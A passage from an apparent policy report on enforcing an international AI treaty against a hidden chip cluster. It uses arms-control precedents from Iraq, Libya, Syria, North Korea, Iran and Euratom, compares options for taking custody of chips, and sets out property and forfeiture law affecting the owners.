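Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the beginning. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to approach trucks carrying calutrons, large magnetic devices for enriching uranium. Western intelligence agencies had largely missed the calutrons because they did not expect anyone to use a method from the 1940s. That September, when 44 inspectors found documents on the nuclear weapons programme and refused to give them back, Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four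 days.

In early 1992 Iraq refused to destroy machines it had used to make missiles and proposed to convert them to civilian work. It gave way after several weeks of pressure from the Security Council. The operator of a hidden AI cluster would have a stronger case for keeping its chips, since they could do useful permitted work without conversion.

Iraq hindered verification most by destroying many missiles and most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991 with no UN observers present. It later failed to produce adequate records, so UNSCOM spent years digging up fragments and comparing them with import documents. UNSCOM accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, but it could not do the same for chemical and biological agents, which have no serial numbers. Chips are more like the missiles because manufacturers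 can number each one and know how many they have sold.

Even with these powers, inspectors missed a great deal for years. Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had made biological weapons. More details emerged that August, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. A defector from a secret AI project could be just as valuable to a treaty body, particularly one with a limited number of inspections.

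Iraq's incentive to cooperate also weakened. Resolution 687 promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But in March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The United States had a veto, so Iraq could reasonably doubt that full compliance would bring relief. A government that loses its chips would need a more credible promise about how the penalty ends, and neither AI draft contains one.

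Resolution 687 did deal with one problem seen in the Nayara case, in which an Indian refiner sued Microsoft for cutting off its service. It required all states to block claims by Iraq, or by anyone in Iraq, over contracts that the sanctions had disrupted. An AI treaty could protect cloud companies in the same way. The Council still had to return to the subject repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003) counts 39 further resolutions on Iraq and Kuwait from 1992 to 2002, though many were not about weapons.

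Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections in August 1998 and with UNSCOM's monitoring at the end of October. In December the UN withdrew its inspectors, and American and British forces bombed about 100 targets over four days. The strikes damaged missile factories, but Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return, and UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002. In early 1999 the press reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders, which made the inspectors' return even harder to negotiate.

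Bombing had been a poor substitute for inspection in 1991 as well. The coalition began its air campaign with two nuclear sites on its target list, and inspectors later found more than 20. A state that took a Protective Action against secret AI clusters could have the same problem, because it can bomb only the buildings it knows about.

After the invasion of 2003, a US-led search team called the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons, although searchers and soldiers found old chemical shells, many of them corroded. The group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Dismantlement had largely worked, but Iraq could not prove it, partly because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to remain unsure. The United States and its allies went to war partly over weapons that no longer existed. This is a strong argument for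 the destruction certificates in the AI drafts, which would protect a government that had scrapped its chips.

### Libya and Syria

Libya gave up its weapons programmes without a war. It announced the decision in December 2003, after about nine months of secret negotiations with Britain and the United States. Two months before the announcement, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libyan centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

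In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment and documents from Libya to Tennessee. A ship took roughly 1,000 tons more in March. Libyan workers crushed over 3,000 unfilled chemical bombs with bulldozers while OPCW inspectors watched. Removing an AI cluster would be a similar job, because much of the Libyan cargo was also industrial equipment. That cargo was out of the country within three months. But Libya was cooperating and much of the equipment was still in crates, which made it easier to remove.

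Libya's chemicals took much longer to remove and destroy. After Muammar Gaddafi lost power in 2011, the new authorities declared a stock of chemical shells that his government had concealed. The last chemicals left the country by ship in 2016, and a German plant finished destroying them in early 2018. Gaddafi's fall, which followed a NATO bombing campaign, made Libya's disarmament deal look worse to other governments. North Korea has cited his fall as a reason to keep its own weapons.

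Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States and Russia, Syria's ally, negotiated a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces packed the chemicals and drove them to the port of Latakia during the country's civil war. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected them there, escorted by warships from several countries, including Russia and China.

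The last shipment of Syria's declared chemical weapons left the country in June 2014. The American ship *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, partly because Albania had refused to host the work after street protests. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed most of the rest, and the work ended in January 2016. Syria said it could not afford the operation, so other governments paid for most of it. A treaty body that removed AI chips would have the opposite problem in choosing where to send them, because many governments would want them.

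Syria kept part of its programme. OPCW investigators determined that it had used chemical weapons several times between 2013 and 2018, as Rozei reports. Syrian forces used sarin in 2017, three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country. They also used chlorine, which the operation had not removed because it is an ordinary industrial chemical. OPCW inspectors had found gaps in Syria's declaration from 2014 onwards but could not make the government explain them.

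### Which lessons apply to chips

Several methods from past arms agreements would work well for AI chips. The violator's own technicians could disconnect the chips while foreign inspectors watch and record serial numbers, as soldiers did with missiles. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records, which might show whether any chips were missing. Disabling the equipment first and destroying it later would also work, and should take days rather than the months navies needed.

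The political conditions are much less likely to transfer to AI chips. Germany and Iraq had lost wars, while Libya and Syria faced far stronger opponents. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles under foreign inspection only because each got something in return. If a hidden cluster of AI chips belonged to the United States or China, none of these cases would show how to force that country to accept losing it. A smaller state without a powerful protector might be easier to compel, and Syria shows that even a protector can help disarm a state if it prefers disarmament to war.

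Chips also have far more civilian uses than the weapons in these cases. War on the Rocks places computing clusters between missile silos, which are large and distinctive, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The same cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the military. Dismantling it could interrupt lawful services, and inspectors might learn secrets unrelated to the breach. The violator would want to erase its data before letting inspectors in, but doing so could destroy evidence of forbidden training.

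Private ownership is another complication, because many AI chips belong to companies, some of them foreign. Governments owned the ships, missiles and chemical weapons, so an order to the state reached the owner directly. The nearest precedent is probably the Krupp steelworks in Germany, where the control commission had thousands of privately owned machines destroyed because they could make weapons. But Krupp was an arms manufacturer, while an investor in a hidden cluster may have known nothing about the training done there. Investors may also have a right to compensation.

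Chips are much easier to hide than missiles. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could look inside buildings, containers and vehicles large enough to hold a banned item. A single AI chip fits in a backpack, so the same rule would open almost every room and cupboard to inspection. Searching for working clusters would be more practical, since 10,000 running chips need a large building, a lot of electricity and constant cooling. Disconnected chips in storage would be harder to find, and a violator could bring them back into use after the inspectors left.

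A country could also replace lost chips quickly. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed about three years between starting a replacement battleship and bringing it into service. By contrast, a wealthy government that lost 10,000 chips might buy or smuggle that many more within a year, unless the treaty also controlled new supplies. The INF Treaty guarded against replacement missiles by stationing up to 30 American inspectors at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah, for up to 13 years. A similar arrangement might work for AI chips because so few factories make the most advanced ones.

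Delay would help a chip owner more than it helped owners of battleships or nerve gas. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over about five or six years, less time than UNSCOM spent in Iraq. A government that obstructed inspectors for that long could use its chips for most of their useful life and then surrender hardware it was ready to replace. An AI treaty would therefore need to stop the chips from working within days of discovery, even if the decision to destroy them took much longer.

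## Nuclear precedents for custody and reversible disablement

Governments have often put nuclear equipment out of use without destroying it, by sealing it in storage, removing essential parts, sending material abroad or placing a plant under outside supervision. Owners accept these measures more readily than dismantlement because they can hope to get the equipment back. However, they may also be able to take it back unlawfully, so the most useful evidence for AI chips is how quickly states have reversed such measures.

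### Powers already in nuclear law

Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, covers both custody and penalties. The agency can require a country to deposit plutonium or similar material that a civil project produces beyond its needs, "in order to prevent stockpiling", even if the country has done nothing wrong. The agency must return the material promptly if the country asks for it for peaceful use under inspection.

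If a country breaks the rules of a project and fails to correct the breach within "a reasonable time", the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can end its assistance and "withdraw any materials and equipment" that it or a member state supplied. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which now has 35 members, can also call on the country to return them. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto.

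These powers cover only what the agency or its members supplied. A similar rule for chips could reach those supplied by the treaty body, but not the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents if the violator had bought the chips itself. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reward for joining, and a right to withdraw that access would be a natural condition of the offer.

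The agency has never put the deposit rule into practice. Between 1978 and 1982, government experts tried to design an international plutonium store based on it, but could not agree on when a country should get its material back. The Board has used its power to cut assistance, for example against Iran in 2007 and North Korea in June 1994. Three days after the 1994 decision, North Korea announced that it was leaving the agency. The Board appears never to have demanded the return of equipment.

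The Statute also requires the agency to protect the material it stores from weather, theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and to avoid building up large amounts in any one country or region. Since 2019 the agency has owned a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, for countries that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel. An international body can therefore own sensitive material on a state's territory, at least when that state volunteers to host it.

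The United States has a similar power as a supplier. Under a 1978 law, most of its nuclear cooperation agreements must give it "the right to require the return" of what it supplied and any material produced with it. The right applies if the partner tests a nuclear explosive or ends its agreement on IAEA inspections. The law does not require this term in agreements with recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include China, so the term is missing where it would be hardest to enforce. The penalties in the MIRI agreement share this weakness.

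Under the 2008 agreement with India, the United States would have to consult India and consider the effect on Indian reactors before exercising its right of return, and it would have to pay fair market value for what it took as well as the cost of removal. The US government does not appear to have exercised a right of return against any partner. American specialists removed the fuel from a US-supplied research reactor at Dalat in 1975, but South Vietnam was an ally whose government was about to fall. An exporter of AI chips could write a right of return into its sales contracts, but it would still need someone to give its crew access to the chips.

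Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has stronger powers over companies. Its inspectors check civil nuclear material in EU countries, and Article 83 of its founding treaty lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, punish a firm directly. The sanctions, from mildest to most severe, are a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, outside administration for up to four months, and the withdrawal of some or all of the firm's nuclear material. National authorities can enforce an order to surrender material.

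### The Lingen case

In 1990 the Commission used the power of administration against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany. The breach was an accident. On 8 May workers left a pallet holding about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium outside, near the store for empty containers, and forgot about it. Three days later another employee was preparing 72 empty containers for return to the parent company in Richland, Washington, and added the pallet to the load. He saw labels warning of radioactive contents, assumed they were out of date and replaced them with labels marked "empty".

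A lorry took the uranium to Luxembourg airport, and an ordinary cargo plane flew it to Seattle. Staff at Richland discovered it on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had removed any of it. Nobody at Lingen had noticed the uranium was missing until Richland called. The company told the Commission the next day.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) found that the company had neither announced an export in advance nor recorded it in its accounts and operating records. The Commission accepted that nobody had intended to divert the uranium. The year's full stock check had found a discrepancy of only about 0.1%. But the Commission considered a warning too mild, because the material could have been enriched further and the plant had no second check to catch such a mistake. It imposed four months of administration, the longest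 period the treaty allows.

The Commission and West Germany jointly chose the administrators, who took over only the duties connected with nuclear accounting. Within that area, they could enter every office, read every document, bring in outside help and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers or staff. Their task was to check the company's internal rules, amend them if necessary and make sure people followed them. The company kept its property and could continue to make fuel.

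The administration ran from 21 August to 21 December 1990. The company sued on 6 October. It argued that it had already tightened its procedures, partly on the orders of the regional environment ministry, and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. In about 11 years it had received over 350 uranium shipments from Richland and returned the empty containers without making this mistake.

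Under the Euratom Treaty, an appeal automatically suspends the sanction unless the court orders otherwise. The Commission asked for such an order in November, saying it needed the administrators to help set up a computerised monitoring system. The company replied that the system mattered less than the Commission claimed, but it did not object to the administration running its full term. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end. The final judgment, the Court of Justice's *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), came on 21 January 1993, too late to affect the administrators' work.

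The administration began 97 days after the first report, even though the company had reported its own mistake and did not dispute the facts. The hidden cluster could complete about 30 forbidden training runs in that time. The rule on appeals would also be dangerous in a chip treaty, since the owner could file a lawsuit and resume training the same day. It would be safer to keep the chips off during an appeal and compensate the owner if the penalty turned out to be wrong.

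The Euratom Treaty, unlike the 2025 AI drafts, requires a legal procedure to protect interests that a sanction harms. A similar rule could help an innocent investor in the hidden cluster.

The other known sanctions under the article have been warnings, some with conditions. In March 1992 the Commission warned the British nuclear site at Dounreay, and the operator had to correct its accounting before a reprocessing plant could resume normal work, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament (1992). This warning, though formally the mildest sanction, therefore kept equipment out of use. The Commission later warned the Sellafield site, without finding that anyone had lost or diverted material (European Commission, 2006). In 2021 it warned a Portuguese research centre and gave it three months to report on its corrections. The Commission seems never to have withdrawn a firm's nuclear material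 as a penalty.

### Disablement at Yongbyon

North Korea made plutonium for its nuclear weapons at Yongbyon, a site with a small reactor, a plant for making its fuel and a reprocessing plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. In 2007 it agreed with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea to shut these facilities down and then disable them. In return it would receive a million tons of heavy fuel oil or aid of equal value. American negotiators wanted disablement to be a middle step between dismantlement and a shutdown, which North Korea could reverse almost at once. They hoped restarting the disabled facilities would take about a year.

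The work began in November 2007. North Korean workers did most of it while American specialists supervised. At the fuel plant they removed tanks, furnaces and lathes. At the reactor they cut cooling pipes, stripped the inside of the cooling tower and began to unload about 8,000 fuel rods. At the reprocessing plant they cut steam pipes and took out the motors that moved doors, cranes and fuel-cutting machines. Much of the removed equipment stayed at the site, under IAEA monitoring.

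By July 2008 workers had completed eight of the 11 agreed steps, a US official told Congress. The ninth, unloading the fuel, was a little over half finished. The other two were removing the reactor's control-rod drives, which had to wait until the fuel was out, and making the unused fuel rods unusable. North Korea had slowed the unloading to press for faster aid deliveries. In June it had also blown up the cooling tower in front of television cameras, which the original plan had not required.

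North Korea stopped the disablement work in August 2008 because the United States had not yet removed it from a list of state sponsors of terrorism. In September it began to put equipment back and had IAEA inspectors take their seals and cameras off the reprocessing plant. The United States removed North Korea from the list on 11 October, and disablement resumed within days. North Korea therefore gained a concession by threatening to reverse the disablement, before it had produced any new plutonium.

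The arrangement collapsed in mid-April 2009, when North Korea expelled the inspectors after the UN Security Council criticised a rocket launch. North Korea announced on 25 April that it had started reprocessing used fuel, and later said that it had finished by the end of August. The fuel probably contained enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Cutting pipes and removing motors had therefore delayed the reprocessing plant's restart by weeks, far less than the year that negotiators wanted.

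The reactor did not run again until 2013. It had lost its cooling tower and most of its usable fuel, so North Korea had to build a new cooling system that used river water and prepare fresh fuel. North Korea might have done this sooner if it had tried harder, so the four years may overstate the technical difficulty. Even so, destroying one large component seems to have delayed a restart much longer than removing many small parts and leaving them nearby.

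An earlier arrangement at Yongbyon relied mainly on seals, and North Korea reversed it just as fast. Under a 1994 deal, the reactor stood idle for eight years and its used fuel lay in a monitored pool. North Korea removed the seals in December 2002, expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and restarted the reactor by February 2003.

### Iran's stored centrifuges, reactor core and uranium

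Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU combined several kinds of custody. Its main aim was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened this from two or three months to about a year.

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and could keep about 6,100 installed. In less than three months, it moved the other 13,000 or so into a hall at its own enrichment site in Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them with cameras and seals. Iran could take machines out of storage only to replace broken ones of the same type. This rule would suit chips well, because the owner of a declared data centre could exchange a failed chip for a stored one without increasing the number installed.

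The storage arrangement held for more than three years, including over a year after the United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits in stages. In September 2019 it started to reinstall advanced centrifuges from storage, and told the inspectors. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a site inside a mountain where the deal had let it keep 1,044 centrifuges but not use them for uranium. This took only a few days because the centrifuges were still in place.

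The older centrifuges in storage became less important as Iran built newer models that enriched uranium several times faster. The same could happen with chips, since a government might buy the latest generation instead of reclaiming its old ones. Iran also reduced the inspectors' access in 2021 and had 27 cameras taken down in June 2022. After that, the IAEA could no longer reliably say how many centrifuges Iran had made, nor could it reconstruct the missing records later.

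Arak, a heavy-water reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, received harsher treatment. In January 2016 Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled its channels with concrete, so that the vessel stayed in Iran but nobody could use it again. Iran agreed to rebuild the reactor with foreign help to a design that would produce much less plutonium. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, revealed that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes like the ones it had filled. Iran never restored the original core, but the spares would have made that easier. The rebuilt reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

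On 28 December 2015 a ship carried more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium from Iran to Russia, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. The enriched uranium never returned, but Iran still had centrifuges and gradually enriched more. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran held nearly ten tonnes of enriched uranium. About 440 kilograms of it was enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

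Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. UN sanctions returned in September, and Iran declared the 2015 nuclear deal over in October. In November the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's uranium stock since the attacks. By late 2026 none of the deal's custody arrangements was still operating.

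Iran's reversals were mostly public and came after the political deal collapsed. Inspectors did not discover that anything had been secretly taken from the storage hall. Monitored storage may therefore be better at deterring secret cheating than at restraining a government that no longer wants the deal. Storing chips this way would still give other governments some warning, which they would not get with an undeclared cluster.

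### Who could retake chips

The hidden cluster could go into sealed storage, remain in use under outside supervision or move to a third country. The times below assume that the chips have no working off-switch and that 50 technicians can each reinstall five servers a day, so reinstalling the 1,250 servers that hold 10,000 chips would take five days.

| Arrangement | Who could most easily retake the chips | Time to finish a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
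|---|---|---|
| **Sealed storage in the violator's country** | The violator's government | About eight days |
| **Supervised operation in the violator's country** | The violator's government, or a local operator with its help | About three days |
| **Hosting in a third country** | The host government | About three days for the host; probably weeks for the owner's government, if the host returned the chips |

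#### Sealed storage

A violator could cut the seals within hours, but it would then need to reconnect the chips before starting the three-day run. Cameras that sent pictures abroad would alert other governments on the first day. Those governments would have about a week to respond, although the ordinary complaint procedure in the AI drafts could take up six of those days before inspectors entered the building.

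Yongbyon is a reason for the custodian to also remove equipment that is hard to replace and keep it outside the country. Network switches are an obvious choice, but a government could buy spares in advance, as Iran did with tubes. Large electrical transformers take longer to replace, though the violator could move the chips to another building with enough power.

Dividing the chips themselves among several storage sites would therefore be better. If a government broke into a site that held 1,000 H100s, it would need about a month for the forbidden run. If inspectors shipped the chips to another country, the government would have to replace them. That is a stronger penalty, but a government would accept it less readily than storage at home.

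The owner's losses during storage may be fair if the owner planned the breach, but they are hard on an innocent investor or a company that only made an accounting mistake.

#### Supervised operation

Lingen is a better model for those owners. A treaty body could appoint a manager to run the cluster and approve every job. The owner would keep title to the cluster. It would also keep remote access, much like a cloud customer, and could keep running existing models for its own customers. The manager would need the power to instruct staff, as the administrators at Lingen had, and enough technicians to check that each job matched its description.

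This is the easiest arrangement to reverse if the violator's government turns against it. The chips are already connected and running, so police could remove the manager in an hour and forbidden training could start the same day. The owner could also cheat without removing anyone, by disguising part of a training run as permitted work. Supervisors might catch this by repeating samples of the work on trusted machines, but the methods are still in development.

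Supervision would be much safer if the manager controlled the chips' licences. If the manager worked abroad and issued only one-day licences, the chips would stop working within a day of a takeover. Without such licences, supervised operation seems suitable mainly for companies whose governments want them to comply.

Choosing the manager could also be difficult. Under the Euratom Treaty, the Commission and the government concerned choose the administrators together. This worked in 1990 because the West German government had not broken any rule. If a government owned the hidden cluster, it could delay its own penalty by rejecting every candidate. A treaty could avoid this by having all parties approve a list of managers before any breach.

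#### Hosting in a third country

The MIRI agreement's notes mention a stronger safeguard, in which states would place chips in third countries before anyone had broken the treaty. The United States and China, for example, could each put some of their AI chips in data centres there and use them remotely. If either broke the treaty, the host could cut off its access or the power within minutes, without anyone having to enter the violator's territory.

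The hosted chips would act as a security deposit. A government caught with the hidden cluster might keep those 10,000 chips for a while, but it would immediately lose access to 100,000 declared ones abroad. This could deter a powerful state that would never let inspectors take equipment from its own soil. Because the hidden cluster could keep running, the threat would work only if the government valued the hosted chips much more than the forbidden model.

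The owner's government would find it hard to get the chips back on its own. It would need the host's permission, at least 30 trucks, cargo aircraft and time to reinstall everything, which would probably take weeks. Taking the chips by force would mean attacking a third country, a far more serious step than breaking a seal at home. Iran's uranium in Russia suggests that property held abroad is less likely to be returned, although Iran had accepted natural uranium in exchange and may not have wanted its original uranium back.

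The host itself could take over the chips immediately and start a forbidden run. Applying the IAEA's rule against large concentrations in one country would reduce this risk. Ten hosts with 1,000 chips each would be less dangerous than one with 10,000, but they would be more expensive to guard and less useful for large scientific calculations. Inspectors would also have to watch the hosts, some of which might have had no AI chips before.

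Hosting the chips also becomes harder as their number grows. Ten thousand H100s and their cooling need roughly 15 megawatts, which many countries could supply. A large share of all American or Chinese AI chips would need gigawatts, so the host countries would need years of construction. Sending some newly made chips straight to host countries would be more practical than moving those already in use.

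Neither power would want to process military or intelligence data in a building that another government controls. Encryption would help, but the host would still have physical access to the machines and might find a way to copy the models on them. Each power would therefore insist on keeping some chips at home, and the chips it deposited abroad would mainly do commercial and scientific work.

Both powers would also have to trust the host to decide fairly when to switch off the chips. A close ally of the violator might leave them running, while an ally of its rival might switch them off on weak evidence. If the host had to wait for a decision by the MIRI agreement's council, the accused power could veto the shutdown. The parties could instead tell hosts in advance to cut off access whenever a neutral technical body ordered it, but the United States and China would then have to accept that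 body's judgement of their own conduct.

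## Property rights and the legality of seizure

A treaty body would address its penalty to a state, but most AI chips belong to someone else. In the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a company may own the chips, a bank may have lent money against them, and customers may be renting them over the internet. A foreign investor may own part of the company, or may own the chips and lease them to it. Loans against chips can be large; in 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with Nvidia chips as collateral.

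### Who could claim what

Each party's claim depends mainly on who broke the treaty. A company may have hidden the cluster from its own government, or the government may have run the cluster itself. The council may also have punished the government by demanding declared chips from companies that obeyed the rules. The table shows the likely results in a legal system like the American one.

| Interest | If the state broke the treaty | If only the company broke it |
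|---|---|---|
| **State** | Little, because it agreed to the penalty when it joined | May recover its costs from the company |
| **Owning company** | Compensation from its own government, if it took no part in the breach | Usually nothing |
| **Lender** | Part of the company's compensation, up to the unpaid loan | The unpaid loan, if the law protects innocent lenders |
| **Cloud customer** | A refund, if its contract provides for one | The same, but the company may be bankrupt |
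| **Foreign investor** | Compensation like a local owner, and perhaps a claim under an investment treaty | Depends on what the investor knew |

Two Supreme Court cases explain why the lender has a stronger claim to compensation than the customer. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had liens, or legal claims, on unfinished navy boats. The government took the boats, which made the liens worthless, and the Court held that the suppliers were entitled to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but the government requisitioned the mill's whole output. The Court denied Omnia compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A customer of the hidden cluster would be in the same position as Omnia.

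### Takings and forfeiture in American law

The US government can take private property for public use, but the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires it to pay "just compensation." Scher and colleagues suggest the United States could use this power to gather chips into monitored facilities and pay their owners.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) would make it hard for the US government to seize AI chips without paying compensation. A federal programme to support raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them nearly $700,000. The Supreme Court ruled that the government must pay compensation for taking personal property, just as it must for land. The growers' right to share any profit from the raisins did not remove that duty. The Court also rejected the argument that the growers had accepted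 the rule by choosing to sell raisins. By the same reasoning, Congress probably could not avoid paying compensation by requiring anyone who owns AI chips to agree to surrender them on demand.

Disabling chips might be cheaper for the government than seizing them. The US Supreme Court has distinguished physically taking property from regulating its use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it remarked that owners of personal property should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless. If the government ordered innocent owners to switch off their chips, a court would probably weigh their losses and expectations against the public purpose, and the owners might get no compensation.

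A government can also destroy property without compensating the owner for it. In the 1920s, a fungus that lived on red cedars was ruining Virginia's apple orchards, and the state ordered owners to cut down cedars growing nearby. The owners received only the cost of removal and the right to keep the wood. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that the state could destroy one kind of property to save another that it considered more valuable. A government destroying chips to prevent a catastrophe could rely on this case. Its argument would be much weaker if it kept the chips for its own researchers, because that would look more like the taking of raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), for which the Court required compensation.

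Property is subject to forfeiture when it is linked to an offence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015), criminal forfeiture is part of a case against a person, while in civil forfeiture the property is the defendant. In a civil case, the owner's innocence is irrelevant unless the statute makes it a defence. No American statute makes undeclared chip clusters forfeitable, so Congress would have to pass one before the treaty was breached.

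*Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) shows how harshly forfeiture can treat an innocent owner. Tina Bennis lost her share of a car after police caught her husband, the co-owner, with a prostitute in it. The US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture by five votes to four, although she had not known what he was doing. The Court found no taking, because a government need not pay for property it has lawfully acquired through forfeiture. *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974) is even closer to the situation of an investor who leases out chips. In that case, a leasing company lost a yacht because its customers had marijuana on board.

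Congress softened the rule in the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000. Under most federal forfeiture laws, owners can now keep their property if they prove that they did not know about the illegal use, or did everything reasonable to stop it once they found out. If the investor in the hidden cluster found out, they would need to lock out the tenant or call the authorities promptly. A lender with a recorded claim on the chips counts as an owner, but an ordinary creditor does not.

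The innocent-owner defence has two exceptions that could matter a great deal for chips. It does not cover forfeiture under customs law, which would be a natural way to prosecute smuggling, or property that is illegal to possess. If a treaty law banned possession of an undeclared cluster, prosecutors could argue that an investor in it had no defence, even though each chip would be legal on its own. Congress could avoid this by writing an innocent-owner defence into the treaty law.

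A company that merely forgot to declare its chips could also argue that forfeiting an entire cluster would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller failed to report $357,144 in lawful cash that he was taking out of the country, and the Supreme Court held that forfeiting all of it would be excessive for a reporting offence. A court could reach the same conclusion about the chips, though it would probably treat deliberate concealment from inspectors as far more serious.

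Custody can be costly for an innocent owner even without forfeiture. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), prosecutors held about $150,000 worth of a wholesaler's medicines as evidence against someone else until the medicines expired. A federal appeals court denied the wholesaler compensation because the government had held them to enforce criminal law. Similarly, an investor who was never accused could get chips back after they had lost nearly all their value and receive no compensation.

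### The chemical weapons model

Congress faced similar questions when the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* distinguishes owners who lose property through enforcement of the treaty from people who break the law.

Owners can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims if either American officials or the convention's international inspectors take their property without just compensation. International organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits, so without this right an owner might have nobody to sue. Claimants must notify the government a year before they file, which gives it time to seek a diplomatic solution but is a long wait for an owner whose cluster is losing value. The Act also bars the government from making anyone waive constitutional rights as a condition of a federal contract or benefit.

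Under the U.S. Code, people convicted of chemical weapons offences forfeit the property involved. They can defend themselves by showing that the property was for a permitted purpose and that its type and quantity fitted that purpose. The Attorney General arranges for forfeited weapons to be destroyed. "The owner or possessor" of the seized property is liable for the government's expenses, and a separate clause requires convicted people to pay for storage, transport and destruction.

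Most of this would work for AI chips, with two changes. The defence would have to depend on whether the owner had declared the chips, since 10,000 chips could have a lawful purpose. And only the violator should pay the costs, because "owner or possessor" could make an innocent leasing company pay the costs of losing its own chips.

The law on biological weapons, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Seizure, Forfeiture, and Destruction* (2026), offers a model for acting quickly. In an emergency, officials with probable cause can seize and destroy biological agents without a warrant. Permanent forfeiture requires notice and a hearing at which the government has to prove its case. A chip law could use the same emergency standard to let officials switch off and seal a cluster, but there would be less reason to allow immediate destruction, because disconnecting a chip removes the danger, while a seized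 biological agent could still infect people.

### European and Chinese rules

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the state to take property only in the public interest, under conditions set by law, and with fair compensation "in good time". The state can confiscate property without compensation after a crime, but innocent third parties have more protection than in *Bennis*. In a 2021 case from Bulgaria, a lorry driver had smuggled ancient coins in his employer's vehicle. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law could not allow the state to confiscate the vehicle if the employer had acted in good faith. An innocent leasing company could use the same argument to recover its chips.

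China's constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property in the public interest, and its Foreign Investment Law promises foreign investors "fair and reasonable" compensation. Its criminal law allows confiscation of an offender's own property used in a crime, which suggests that an innocent owner's chips should be safe. The State Compensation Law provides for returning property that officials have wrongly seized. These rights would probably be hard to enforce against a national security decision, because Chinese courts have little independence from the government.

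### How much 10,000 chips are worth

At the MIRI agreement's 2025 price, which works out at $31,250 per chip, the 10,000 chips cost $312.5 million. Compensation under American law is normally the market value on the date of the taking, which could be far lower. The table gives the chips' value under two assumptions, a steady loss of value over five years and a loss of 30% of the remaining value each year.

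| Age of the chips | Steady loss over five years | 30% loss each year |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | $312.5 million | $312.5 million |
| **One year** | $250 million | $219 million |
| **Two years** | $187.5 million | $153 million |
| **Three years** | $125 million | $107 million |
| **Four years** | $62.5 million | $75 million |

Suppose that officials disable two-year-old chips and take ownership two years later, after a long dispute. On the steady schedule, the award is $187.5 million if the court values the chips as of the first date and $62.5 million if it uses the second. A government could therefore save $125 million by waiting to take ownership. A treaty law should value the chips as of the moment the owner loses the use of them and add interest until payment.

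The loan can matter as much as the date. If the owner still owed a bank $200 million, the bank could claim all of either award. The owner would get nothing and still owe the rest of the loan.

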